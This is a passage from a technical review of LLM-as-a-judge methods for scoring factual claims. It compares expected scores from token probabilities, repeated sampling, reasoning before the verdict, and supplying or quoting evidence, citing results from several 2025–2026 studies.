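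Dividing by Σ p(v) corrects for probability that the model gives to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a sentence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to rate responses from 0 to 100, omits this division from its formula. In its example, a 60% probability of 30 and a 40% probability of 40 give 34. If a tenth of the probability went to other words, the same split between 30 and 40 would give 30.6.

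Each score also has to be a single token. If a model writes 17 as "1" followed by "7", the probability of "1" covers 1 and everything from 10 to 19. A twenty-point scale can avoid this problem by using letters, from A for the lowest score to T for the highest. Providers may limit how many probabilities they return per token. Gemini 2.5 Flash returns at most 20, which is enough for the twenty letters but not for a 0–100 scale.

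An expected score of 5 out of 10 can mean that the model is sure of a 5, or that it is split evenly between 0 and 10. Losing this distinction is usually acceptable for ranking claims, since the model is unsure whether the claim is true in both cases. Averaging can't correct a model that is confidently wrong. If the model reasons before it scores, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

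A true/false prompt allows the same calculation. If True counts as 1 and False as 0, the expected score is p(True)/(p(True) + p(False)). The AUROC of Gulati and Wunder's judges rose by between 0.15 and 0.29 when the program used a probability of this kind instead of the yes/no verdict. Where probabilities are available, a scorer can therefore return fine-grained numbers without asking the model to use a numeric scale.

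### Finer scales on agent runs

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the expected score on a harder kind of judgment. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read one successful and one failed attempt by AI agents at the same task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and graded both on a twenty-letter scale. Pairwise accuracy, which is how often the successful attempt had the higher expected score, rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of score levels rose from 1 to 20.

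The finer scale probably explains only part of the improvement. The 77.5% appears to come from averaging 16 evaluations per pair, since a single evaluation with twenty levels reached 74.7%. The meaning of "one level" is also unclear, because a scale with one possible score would tie every pair. It may mean that the program read only the most probable letter. If so, the comparison tests how the score is read more than it tests the scale.

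The researchers also report the average gap between the scores of successful and failed attempts, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. This ratio rose from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a bell curve, that increase would raise accuracy only from 78.1% to 78.8%. Most of the 4.4-point rise in accuracy therefore probably came from breaking ties, which count as errors when accuracy is calculated.

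One of their examples separates the two effects. Two agents rewrote a slow database query, and one did not properly check that its version gave the same output. Gemini graded the pair 100 times. The last column below gives half credit for ties, as AUROC does.

| How the program read the score | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher | With half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
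| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

Reading off the expected score helped even when ties received half credit, so the probabilities contained information about which run was better. The further gain from using twenty levels is small enough to be due to chance. These results also come from a single pair, which the researchers chose to illustrate their method.

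Across the whole benchmark, using the most likely score produced ties on 26.7% of pairs with one evaluation and 5.5% with sixteen. Kwok and colleagues note that one evaluation with the expected score is about as accurate as sixteen with the most likely score, which would greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed. With half credit for ties, however, the sixteen evaluations would reach roughly 77.5% accuracy, the same as sixteen with the expected score. Averaging several printed scores can partly substitute for averaging over the probabilities in one call, because both recover differences that are lost in a single printed number.

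Applying these results to factual claims is an inference. The judge only had to pick the better of two attempts shown in one prompt, whereas a claim scorer normally sees one claim at a time and has to apply the same standard in every call.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Many of the strongest models can't supply an expected score directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, return only text through their public interfaces, according to Kwok and colleagues.

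The simplest substitute is to sample the score repeatedly. If a program asks for the score 20 times at temperature 1, the share of replies that give each score estimates that score's probability, and the average of the replies estimates the expected score. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses this version of G-Eval with a scale from 0 to 4.

Sampling takes more compute and leaves some noise. For claim A above, single printed scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.13. That is precise enough to rank A above B almost every time, but two claims with expected scores of 8.20 and 8.10 would often come out in the wrong order. Averaging doesn't help at temperature 0, because the model then prints nearly the same score every time.

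Kwok and colleagues propose using two models. GPT-5.5 compares the two attempts, writes out its reasoning and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The program then passes the attempts and the reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which, unlike GPT-5.5, exposes its probabilities. The program computes the expected scores from those probabilities. The table compares this method with using GPT-5.5's own scores. The third column gives half credit for ties and is calculated from the reported tie rates.

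| Evaluations averaged | GPT-5.5's own scores | The same, with half credit for ties | GPT-5.5's reasoning, scored by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The two-model method gains 5.2 points with a single evaluation, but the gain disappears when ties receive half credit. Using GPT-5.5's scores alone and breaking ties at random would have done equally well.

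An open model may be a better solution for factual claims, because anyone who runs one can read all of its probabilities and get a fine-grained score from a single call. If the open model is weaker, its poorer judgment may outweigh this advantage, depending on the claims. A few hundred labelled examples would be enough to compare the AUROC of the open model's expected score with that of a stronger model's printed score.

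## Does reasoning before the verdict help?

A program can read a model's uncertainty from its probabilities only if that uncertainty remains when the model writes its score. Reasoning beforehand may resolve the uncertainty or only hide it. These opposing effects could explain why reasoning gave such inconsistent gains in Chen and colleagues' test of sixteen prompts.

### Working out the answer, or settling on one

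Suppose a company report gives revenue of $40 million for 2023 and $46 million for 2024 but doesn't state the growth rate, and a model must judge the claim that revenue grew by 15%. If the model must answer at once, it has to do the subtraction and division within the computation that produces a single token. If it reasons first, it can write 46 − 40 = 6 and 6/40 = 0.15, then compare the result with the claim. Reasoning first should help in the same way when a claim combines facts from distant passages.

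Now suppose the text says that the company "paused sales indefinitely" of a product, and the claim is that it abandoned the product. One line of reasoning might stress that sales have stopped, while another might stress that a pause can end. Whichever one the model writes, the score will probably follow from it. If r is a line of reasoning, the overall probability of "true" is

p(true) = Σ p(r) × p(true | r), summed over every line of reasoning r that the model might write.

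A single reply shows only p(true | r), the probability of "true" after one line of reasoning r. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the possible lines lead the model to give "true" a probability of 0.98, and the other 40% lead it to give 0.02. The overall probability of "true", p, is then 0.596, but the program reads either 0.98 or 0.02. The variance of the verdict, p(1 − p), is 0.241. Only 0.020 of this comes from uncertainty within a line of reasoning. The other 0.221 comes from differences between lines, which one reply can't reveal.

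This hurts both discrimination and stability. If 95% of the lines would favour a second claim and each claim gets one reply, the second scores higher 38% of the time, the two tie 59% of the time, and the first scores higher 3% of the time. A model that answered immediately with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 would always rank the second claim higher. The first claim's score would also switch between 0.98 and 0.02 in 48% of pairs of runs. Greedy decoding would prevent this by producing the same line every time, but that line would be no more likely to be right. Sampling several lines and averaging their scores would make the score reflect the model's uncertainty again, but would require more calls.

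The example assumes that the model's immediate probabilities match those it would give after reasoning. They may not, and for the revenue claim the immediate answer could be little better than a guess.

### Four judges, with and without reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured both the loss of spread and its effect on accuracy. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained for evaluation. Each judge scored one response at a time from 1 to 9, scored two responses in the same prompt, and picked the better of two responses, all with and without writing a short explanation before the verdict.

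The test data were 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench and the 1,132 comparisons from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for preferring the response that people preferred and half a point for a tie. For each judgment, the researchers took both the most likely score and the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the model's probabilities.

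The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases (four judges, three formats, with and without reasoning, on five sets of pairs). When the judges gave scores and the program used the expected score, they did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. These cases share judges and data, so they aren't independent. The table gives accuracy in percent when judges scored one response at a time, the format closest to scoring a claim.

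| Judge and benchmark | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, without | Expected score, with reasoning | Expected score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 81.9 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 74.9 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B, RewardBench | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
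| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 59.5 | 66.2 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, RewardBench | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, MT-Bench | 72.5 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 81.6 |

On RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the expected score by 6.5 points on average, but raised the accuracy of the most likely score by only 1.4. The gain for the expected score came almost entirely from the small models. The accuracy of GPT-4o's expected score rose 0.6 points on one benchmark and fell 0.4 on the other. Its most likely score was slightly more accurate with reasoning on both benchmarks, so someone who can see only GPT-4o's printed score would not have gained accuracy on them by removing the reasoning.

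The expected score did better mainly because it broke ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the expected score picked the right response 72% of the time. Ties already earned half credit, so breaking them should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 points. The actual gain was 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, against an actual gain of 7.1. In Kwok and colleagues' tests on agent runs, much of the advantage of expected scores disappeared once ties received half credit. On RewardBench the advantage remained, because the score probabilities contained information about which of the tied responses was better.

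A finer scale wouldn't have had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for scores from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied slightly more often (20%), and the accuracy of its expected score fell from 88.0% to 86.7%.

### How much spread the reasoning removed

Wang and colleagues also report the average standard deviation of the score distribution for GPT-4o and Llama, after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1.

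| Judge and format | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scores one response | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, scores two responses | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o, picks the better | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama, scores one response | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama, scores two responses | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
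| Llama, picks the better | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

Reasoning narrowed the distribution in every row. In the first row, GPT-4o's typical spread fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the original 1-to-9 scale. With so little spread, the expected score is usually close to the most likely one.

The loss of spread can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, though. When scoring single responses from RewardBench, GPT-4o lost 62% of its spread and 0.6 points of accuracy, while Llama lost 41% of its spread and 6.6 points. Perhaps only GPT-4o's explanations contained enough good analysis to make up for the lost information.

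The way the program found scores may also explain part of the small models' loss. When these models didn't reason, the researchers began their replies with words such as "Rating A:", so that the next token would be a score. When they did reason, the program had to find the score in a longer reply, and it recorded the lowest score, 1, if it found none. This seems to have happened with Mistral. When it reasoned and scored one response at a time, its expected scores were right on only 54.5% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, barely better than chance, compared with 89.2% when it reasoned and scored both responses in one prompt.

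When the task was to pick the better of two responses, reasoning instead helped the small judges, raising Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2% with the expected score. Direct comparison is harder for a weak model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit of reasoning outweighed the loss of spread in the scores.

All of these judges rated general quality, which included helpfulness, depth, creativity and accuracy. Such ratings are a matter of degree, like deciding whether "paused indefinitely" amounts to "abandoned". The results are therefore a reasonable guide to claims that depend on how wording is interpreted, if the scorer's probabilities are available, but a poor guide to claims that need a calculation. The study also used only one reasoning prompt per format, asked only for a short explanation, and included no models trained to reason at length.

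### Doubt that the score no longer shows

The same loss appears when researchers try to detect errors in a model's own answers. According to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), prompting a model to reason makes its answers more reliable but makes the remaining errors harder for detection methods to catch. Such prompting may still be worthwhile for someone who wants correct answers, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know which answers to distrust.

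A judge's internal activations may still reflect its uncertainty even when its score no longer does. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a linear probe, a simple formula trained on these activations to estimate how likely the judge's verdict is to be right. The probe gives calibrated estimates for judges that reason, without further sampling. It requires labelled training examples and access to the activations, so it suits people who run an open model themselves.

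### More or less reasoning when the answer is known

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten newer models, all of which reason before they reply. The models judged 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions in many subjects. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the official solution, and returned a Boolean verdict. The study covered 60 designs, combining the ten models with three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort.

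The designs were 96.5% accurate on average, ranging from 92.7% to 98.3%. Reasoning effort made almost no difference. The judges made 623 errors in 18,000 verdicts with default effort and 644 with low effort. Leniency, the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer, was 69.2% with default effort and 66.9% with low effort.

Individual verdicts changed more than these totals suggest. Switching between the two levels of effort changed 2% of verdicts, or about 12 in each set of 600, while an average design made only 21 errors. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, and some would presumably also happen if the same judge ran again at the same level of effort.

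Every design used some reasoning, so the comparison is only between less reasoning and more. The task also required little reasoning, however hard the original question was, because a judge with the official solution mostly needs to recognise whether two answers are equivalent. The result therefore applies to claims that the reference text states almost directly, and for those it is a good argument against paying for extra reasoning. The revenue claim differs because the scorer has to derive the figure itself.

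The prompt and the model mattered much more than the reasoning effort. Changing the model moved accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average and leniency by 23.2, while changing the reasoning effort moved them by 0.1 and 2.3. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient, at 97.2%, and GPT-5.6 Terra the least, at 41.1%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the Gemini judge may have favoured answers from a related model.

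Detailed prompts cut leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, but this does not necessarily mean that the judge improved. Leniency is a share of the errors, so it also falls when a judge wrongly rejects more correct answers. The table gives the number of errors in the 12,000 verdicts for each prompt. The second and third columns are calculated from the reported leniency.

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | All errors | Errors on the 47 disputed answers | Errors on the other answers |
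|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 330 | 76 | 406 | 359 | 47 |
| Short, with examples | 283 | 103 | 386 | 329 | 57 |
| Detailed | 249 | 226 | 475 | 316 | 159 |

The detailed prompt prevented 81 wrongful acceptances but added 150 wrongful rejections. One reason may be that it required judges to check the reasoning behind an answer and to reject the whole response for one critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. A response with the right answer but a flawed derivation could pass under the minimal prompt and fail under the detailed one.

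The last two columns point to the labels as another reason. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the designs agreed, and their majority verdict became the correct label. Vaugrante and Hagendorff labelled only the other 47 by hand. On those 47, the detailed prompt made the fewest errors. All of its extra errors were on answers labelled by the judges, where a strict judge that correctly rejects the majority verdict is marked wrong. This method also inflates the 96.5%, because a mistake shared by all 60 designs would be scored as correct. Accuracy on the 47 disputed answers was 64.4%.

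Detailed instructions also made GPT-5 stricter in Ghafoor and colleagues' study of false health claims, where it rejected only 33% of the claims under the basic prompt. The study included no true claims, so it could not measure whether GPT-5 wrongly rejected more of those too.

### When the scorer has to check a document

Several studies compared judges with and without reasoning on the task of checking text against a source. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small, one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to write a short rationale and then a Boolean verdict. They took the training examples from LLM-AggreFact, a collection introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024), in which people labelled whether documents support claims. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rationales, and they kept the 24,100 examples on which its verdict matched the human label. They trained a second version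 on the same examples without the rationales.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared two ordinary open models with versions trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek's R1. The researchers corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous cases, leaving a test set of 1,590 claims from fourteen benchmarks. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) asked models to mark the exact words in a response that its source didn't support, in tasks ranging from summaries to translations.

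| Judge | Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no extra training | Balanced accuracy | 55.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained by Rao and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 57.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary and R1-trained | Macro-F1 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary and R1-trained | Macro-F1 | 81.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, marking unsupported words | F1 | 29.8 | 44.2 |
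| GPT-5-mini, marking unsupported words | F1 | 42.5 | 49.8 |

Reasoning helped in every row except the first, where a very small model was only prompted to think step by step. Training reversed that result. The gain of 20.6 points in the second row probably overstates what reasoning adds, because the version trained without rationales seems to have learned unusually little. Training on 24,100 examples improved it by less than two points, while AlignScore, a classifier about a third of its size, reaches 70.4 on the same test without writing any reasoning. On a separate set of scientific claims, the version without rationales had a balanced accuracy of 21.7, well below the 50 that guessing would give, which suggests faulty output more than weak judgment.

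The two versions also received different amounts of training signal, because a rationale contains dozens of tokens of a stronger model's analysis while a bare label is one word. The experiment therefore supports training a small verifier on rationales, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning when the verifier scores a claim.

The gains for the two larger models are smaller and more believable. Seo and colleagues' prompt apparently led the ordinary models to give a rationale too, so the study comes closer to comparing brief reasoning with longer, trained reasoning. With 1,590 claims, the margin of error on each figure is about two points, so Qwen's gain of 1.7 could be due to chance. The label corrections don't explain the gains, since both models also improved on the uncorrected data, by 2.8 and 1.9 points.

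Reasoning can't supply a skill that the model lacks. Rao and colleagues turned school-level word problems into 2,634 claims that are true only if the arithmetic is correct. Their trained verifier got only 52.2% of these claims right with reasoning, compared with 49.4% for the version without it. After further training on some arithmetic and scientific examples, it reached 61.0%. Reasoning ought to be most useful for claims like these, but telling a small scorer to calculate doesn't ensure that it will judge them correctly.

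When Rao and colleagues sorted the verifier's rationales by length, accuracy was highest for medium-length rationales. The verifier tended to accept claims after very short rationales, often because the claims shared wording with the document, and to reject claims that the document did support after very long ones. Harder claims probably produce longer rationales, so cutting a long rationale short might not improve the verdict.

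In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), the Qwen3 models found more of the errors in one set of texts and answered "uncertain" less often when their built-in reasoning was switched on. In some cases, the models recalled a date or affiliation while reasoning that settled the matter. But reasoning may also have made them more willing to give a definite verdict, and separating these explanations would require the number of false alarms as well as the share of errors found.

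### Small judges that compare two responses

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest advantage for built-in reasoning. Three small Qwen3 models picked the better of two RewardBench responses, with reasoning off and then on, and were given every pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

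| Kind of pair | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64.0, 83.0 | 86.5, 93.0 | 95.1, 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 44.5, 46.6 | 46.6, 60.1 | 60.1, 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8, 48.1 | 71.6, 71.7 | 84.2, 87.7 |
| Reasoning problems | 51.5, 70.3 | 65.8, 86.9 | 77.1, 96.1 |

For the largest model, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised it by 4.5 points and took about eight times as much. Reasoning may increase waiting time by more than it increases computation, because a model can read examples in parallel but has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

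These results mostly agree with Wang and colleagues' finding on the same benchmark, though they appear to contradict it. Jayarao and colleagues' judges picked between two responses, a format in which reasoning also helped Wang and colleagues' small judges. Jayarao and colleagues used only the printed choice, so their results could not suffer if reasoning narrowed the spread of the judge's probabilities. Their Qwen3 models had also learned to reason in training, while Wang and colleagues' Llama and Mistral models were only instructed to explain themselves.

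Safety was the exception. The largest model scored 95.3% with a rubric (a written list of what counts as a good or bad refusal) and no reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. The judge presumably didn't know the policy, and it couldn't work out by reasoning a policy that wasn't in the prompt. The same probably applies to factual claims that depend on a convention, such as whether 1,000.3 supports "about 1,000". Stating the convention in the prompt would settle such cases with less computation than reasoning.

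Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes altered the largest model's choices. Reversing the order of the responses left 83% of its choices unchanged without reasoning and 91% with it. Inserting an irrelevant sentence, such as one about volunteering at an animal shelter, left 89% unchanged without reasoning and 94% with it. This kind of stability differs from agreement between identical reruns. Reasoning might also make a claim scorer less sensitive to any irrelevant sentences in its reference text.

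*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for larger models. Removing the explanation before the verdict made most judges less consistent on easy comparisons. The effect varied on hard comparisons. Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while a few of the strongest models were just as consistent or improved slightly.

### Reasoning that the answerer wrote

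A judge can also receive reasoning from the model whose answer it is checking. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this with ten judges and 500 questions from each of four datasets. The judges received either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and gave a Boolean verdict without writing any reasoning of their own.

Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of Natural Questions correctly. The table shows how five judges assessed its answers. In each cell, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its reasoning. All figures are calculated from the reported shares.

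| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 84%, 96% | 0.67, 0.55 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19%, 57% | 75%, 85% | 0.78, 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 30%, 29% | 89%, 83% | 0.79, 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 91%, 75% | 0.73, 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 91%, 56% | 0.81, 0.74 |

The weaker judges accepted wrong answers far more often. In one case, Qwen3-8B misidentified the woman in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Its reasoning placed the song on the wrong album and gave a fluent story about a fan who took part in the filming, and weak judges accepted the answer.

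In response, the strong judges accepted fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones. More than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that rejects more answers will tend to agree with the truth more often. Tu and colleagues count the change as a partial success because Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0% of the answers, but Claude also rejected nearly half of the correct answers, and its balanced accuracy fell. Of the five judges in the table, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and only slightly.

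On the school-level problems in GSM8K, the same bias makes the judge look more accurate because most of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the problems correctly. Showing it the reasoning when it judged those answers raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it accepted 99% of them, including most of the wrong ones. Reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, made every judge accept more answers.

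Irrelevant statements in the reasoning also affected the judges' verdicts. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, without changing the answers. GPT-4o accepted 49% of the answers without these statements, 18% with them at the beginning of the reasoning, and 39% with them at the end. Making the statements false had no consistent further effect.

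A judge should score each factual claim without seeing the answerer's reasoning. Most pipelines already remove the reasoning when they extract claims from an answer, but the judge could still see it if they ask a model to check its own claims in the same conversation. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them. As a separate judge, it accepted 61.7% when it saw the reasoning and 53.7% when it saw only the answers.

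Tu and colleagues' study doesn't show that a judge's own reasoning would mislead it in the same way. The judges in the study had only their memory to check a persuasive argument against, whereas a scorer that reasons from the reference text can check its steps against that text.

### A reason written after the score

Some prompts ask for the score before the reason, so the reason can't change the score. The same is true of structured output when the "score" field comes before the "reason" field.

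Asking for a justification might still change the score slightly, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes the score. None of these studies tested this. A model with built-in reasoning may also have reasoned about the claim before it writes the score or the justification.

When the program reads the model's probabilities, putting the score first keeps the spread of those probabilities intact and still gives a human reviewer an explanation. But the explanation justifies whichever score the model happened to write and, as Wang and colleagues point out, can't reflect the other scores to which the model gave some probability. If the model gave "true" a probability of 55% and wrote "true", the explanation will probably support "true" as though there had been no doubt.

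They suggest writing several explanations, each after a different score. For a borderline claim, a program could insert "true" as the verdict and ask the model to explain it, then do the same with "false". The reviewer would see the best case for each verdict, along with a probability that neither explanation had influenced.

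## Does supplying or quoting the evidence help?

A developer can change how a scorer uses evidence in three ways that are easy to confuse. The developer can supply a reference text where there was none, have a program or another model mark the relevant passages beforehand, or require the scorer to quote the relevant passages from the unmarked text before giving a verdict. Only supplying a new reference text adds information. Marking and quoting direct attention to information the scorer already had, so there is less reason to expect large gains from them.

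### Giving the scorer a text

Chen and colleagues had four small open models score claims with and without the reference text, on biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions. With the text, more true claims survived conformal filtering and fewer answers were left empty. The gains were largest at strict targets and smaller for SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest model. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

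All the scorers, with or without the text, reasoned first, gave a numeric score and combined several replies. Only those with the text were told to quote it, so the comparison measures the combined effect of supplying the text and asking for quotations. Most of the gain probably comes from the text, since asking for quotations brought no reliable gain in the test of sixteen prompts.

The pattern at strict targets makes sense because a scorer that relies on memory will give some plausible falsehoods very high scores. A strict target requires a threshold above nearly all of those scores, and that threshold also rejects many true claims.

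The labels also favoured scorers that had the text, because the labelling model judged each claim against it. Without the passage, a scorer that knew *The Office* well would accept the claim that Michael Scott founded a paper company, and would be marked wrong because the passage didn't support it. A scorer needs the text to judge whether the text supports a claim, but these results probably overstate how much the text helps in judging whether a claim is true.

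Chen and colleagues also assumed that the scorer receives the right text. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of claims about US Supreme Court law, compared a model working from memory with the same model searching the open web for evidence. With the same prompt, the model gave the correct verdict on 60.0% of claims from memory and 57.4% with search. It was also slightly worse at naming the relevant cases when it searched. The drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that searching helped.

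Judges sometimes give a verdict even when the text they are given is irrelevant. In one condition, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* removed the evidence for each of the 300 claims and left only passages written for other claims. The judge with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, 27 of them correctly, and the one with 27 billion did so on 21, 17 of them correctly. The judges were probably using their memory or hints in the other passages. That might be acceptable if the task is to judge whether a claim is true, but a judge asked whether the text supports the claim should have declined to give a verdict.

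### Marking the evidence beforehand

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) selects evidence in one model call and judges the claim in another. A program splits the source into numbered sentences, and a model returns the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false. The program then looks up those sentences, so the model can't invent a quotation. For sentences from the original source, the verdict prompt includes the whole surrounding passage, because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010" is useless without the text that identifies the man and the company.

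VeriTrail was compared with ordinary retrieval, which picks the passages most similar to the claim, on 734 claims from summaries of books and 560 claims from answers about news articles. Both methods used GPT-4o and the same verdict prompt. VeriTrail's balanced accuracy was 83.6% on the books and 76.3% on the news, compared with 76.5% and 74.0% for retrieval. The improvement can't be attributed to sentence selection alone, because VeriTrail also checks the intermediate summaries behind the final text and can search again after rejecting a claim.

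Those repeated searches show that missing evidence and looking for more both have drawbacks. The table compares a version that stops after one rejection with the version above, which stops only after three in a row. The figures are calculated from the reported recall.

| | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Books, stops after one rejection | 17% | 14% |
| Books, stops after three | 4% | 29% |
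| News, stops after one rejection | 24% | 10% |
| News, stops after three | 3% | 44% |

Some of the wrongful rejections presumably happened because the selection step missed a relevant sentence. Searching again can find that sentence, but each extra search is another chance to accept an unsupported claim.

Supplying evidence helps little if the judge would have found the problem without it. *ProofPatch* (2026) studies a related task, judging whether a mathematical statement written for the proof checker Lean matches the informal original. Adding evidence from Lean to the model's prompt left accuracy almost unchanged (84.0% with it, 84.5% without). Lean refuted or found a contradiction in 47 of the statements, but the judge had already flagged 40 of them.

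### How a quotation can mislead

Asking the scorer to quote the evidence before scoring could help in two ways. The quotation puts the relevant sentence just before the score, which may otherwise be thousands of words earlier in the text. A program can also search the reference text for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing, and reject the reply if they aren't there.

A genuine quotation can still support the wrong verdict. Suppose a report on a drug trial contains these two invented sentences:

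> Patients who took the drug had 30% fewer strokes than those who took the placebo. The difference disappeared when the investigators excluded two clinics that had falsified their records.

The claim is that the trial showed the drug prevents strokes. The scorer quotes the first sentence, which concerns the right drug and outcome. The quote passes string matching because it is in the report word for word, and the scorer might give the claim 0.9. But the second sentence removes the basis for the claim, so the score should be close to 0.

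When the same call produces the quotation and the score, the model still has the second sentence in its input, although the quotation it has just written may make it more likely to accept the claim. A separate call that receives only the quotation lacks the second sentence and can't recover it by reasoning. Giving that call the whole paragraph avoids this problem.

The wording of the instruction may matter too. Chen and colleagues ask the model for the parts of the text that "directly support your scoring decision", which could lead it to decide first and then look for support. The model would be more likely to bring up the falsified records if it were asked for the strongest passage on each side.

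Evidence spread over several passages causes a different problem. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One passage mentions one purchase, another mentions the other, and a third describes the strategy. No single quotation supports the whole claim, so a scorer that looks for one may reject it. On general claims, the small verifier that Rao and colleagues trained made two main errors. It accepted claims that shared the document's wording, and it failed to combine evidence from different places. The verifier didn't have to quote evidence, but quoting could plausibly make both errors worse.

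String matching is also less useful for rejected claims. If the text never mentions the subject of a claim, the judge has nothing to quote, and anyone checking the rejection still has to read the whole text.

### Tests of quoting before the verdict

There is little direct evidence on whether quoting helps. Chen and colleagues compared sixteen prompts for judging factual claims, varying whether the prompt told the model to quote the evidence. Other recent experiments tested something similar.

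The closest study is *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026). Four judges labelled 285 claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims checked by professional fact-checkers, and each judge received the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected. In the test condition, the judge first listed the items of evidence for and against the claim. It then gave its verdict in a new call, which included the claim, the same evidence and the list. The instructions for the verdict were unchanged.

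Xu studied claims with conflicting evidence, which judges often label "supported" or "refuted" instead of "conflicting". The table shows how often judges made this error, and how often they wrongly answered "conflicting" when the evidence pointed one way. Each cell gives the figure without the list, then the figure with it. The second figures for GPT-5.6 Terra and Mistral Small 4 are calculated from the reported changes.

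| Judge | One-sided verdict on conflicting evidence | "Conflicting" on one-sided evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3%, 18.0% | 9.0%, 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2%, 22.1% | 5.1%, 8.2% |
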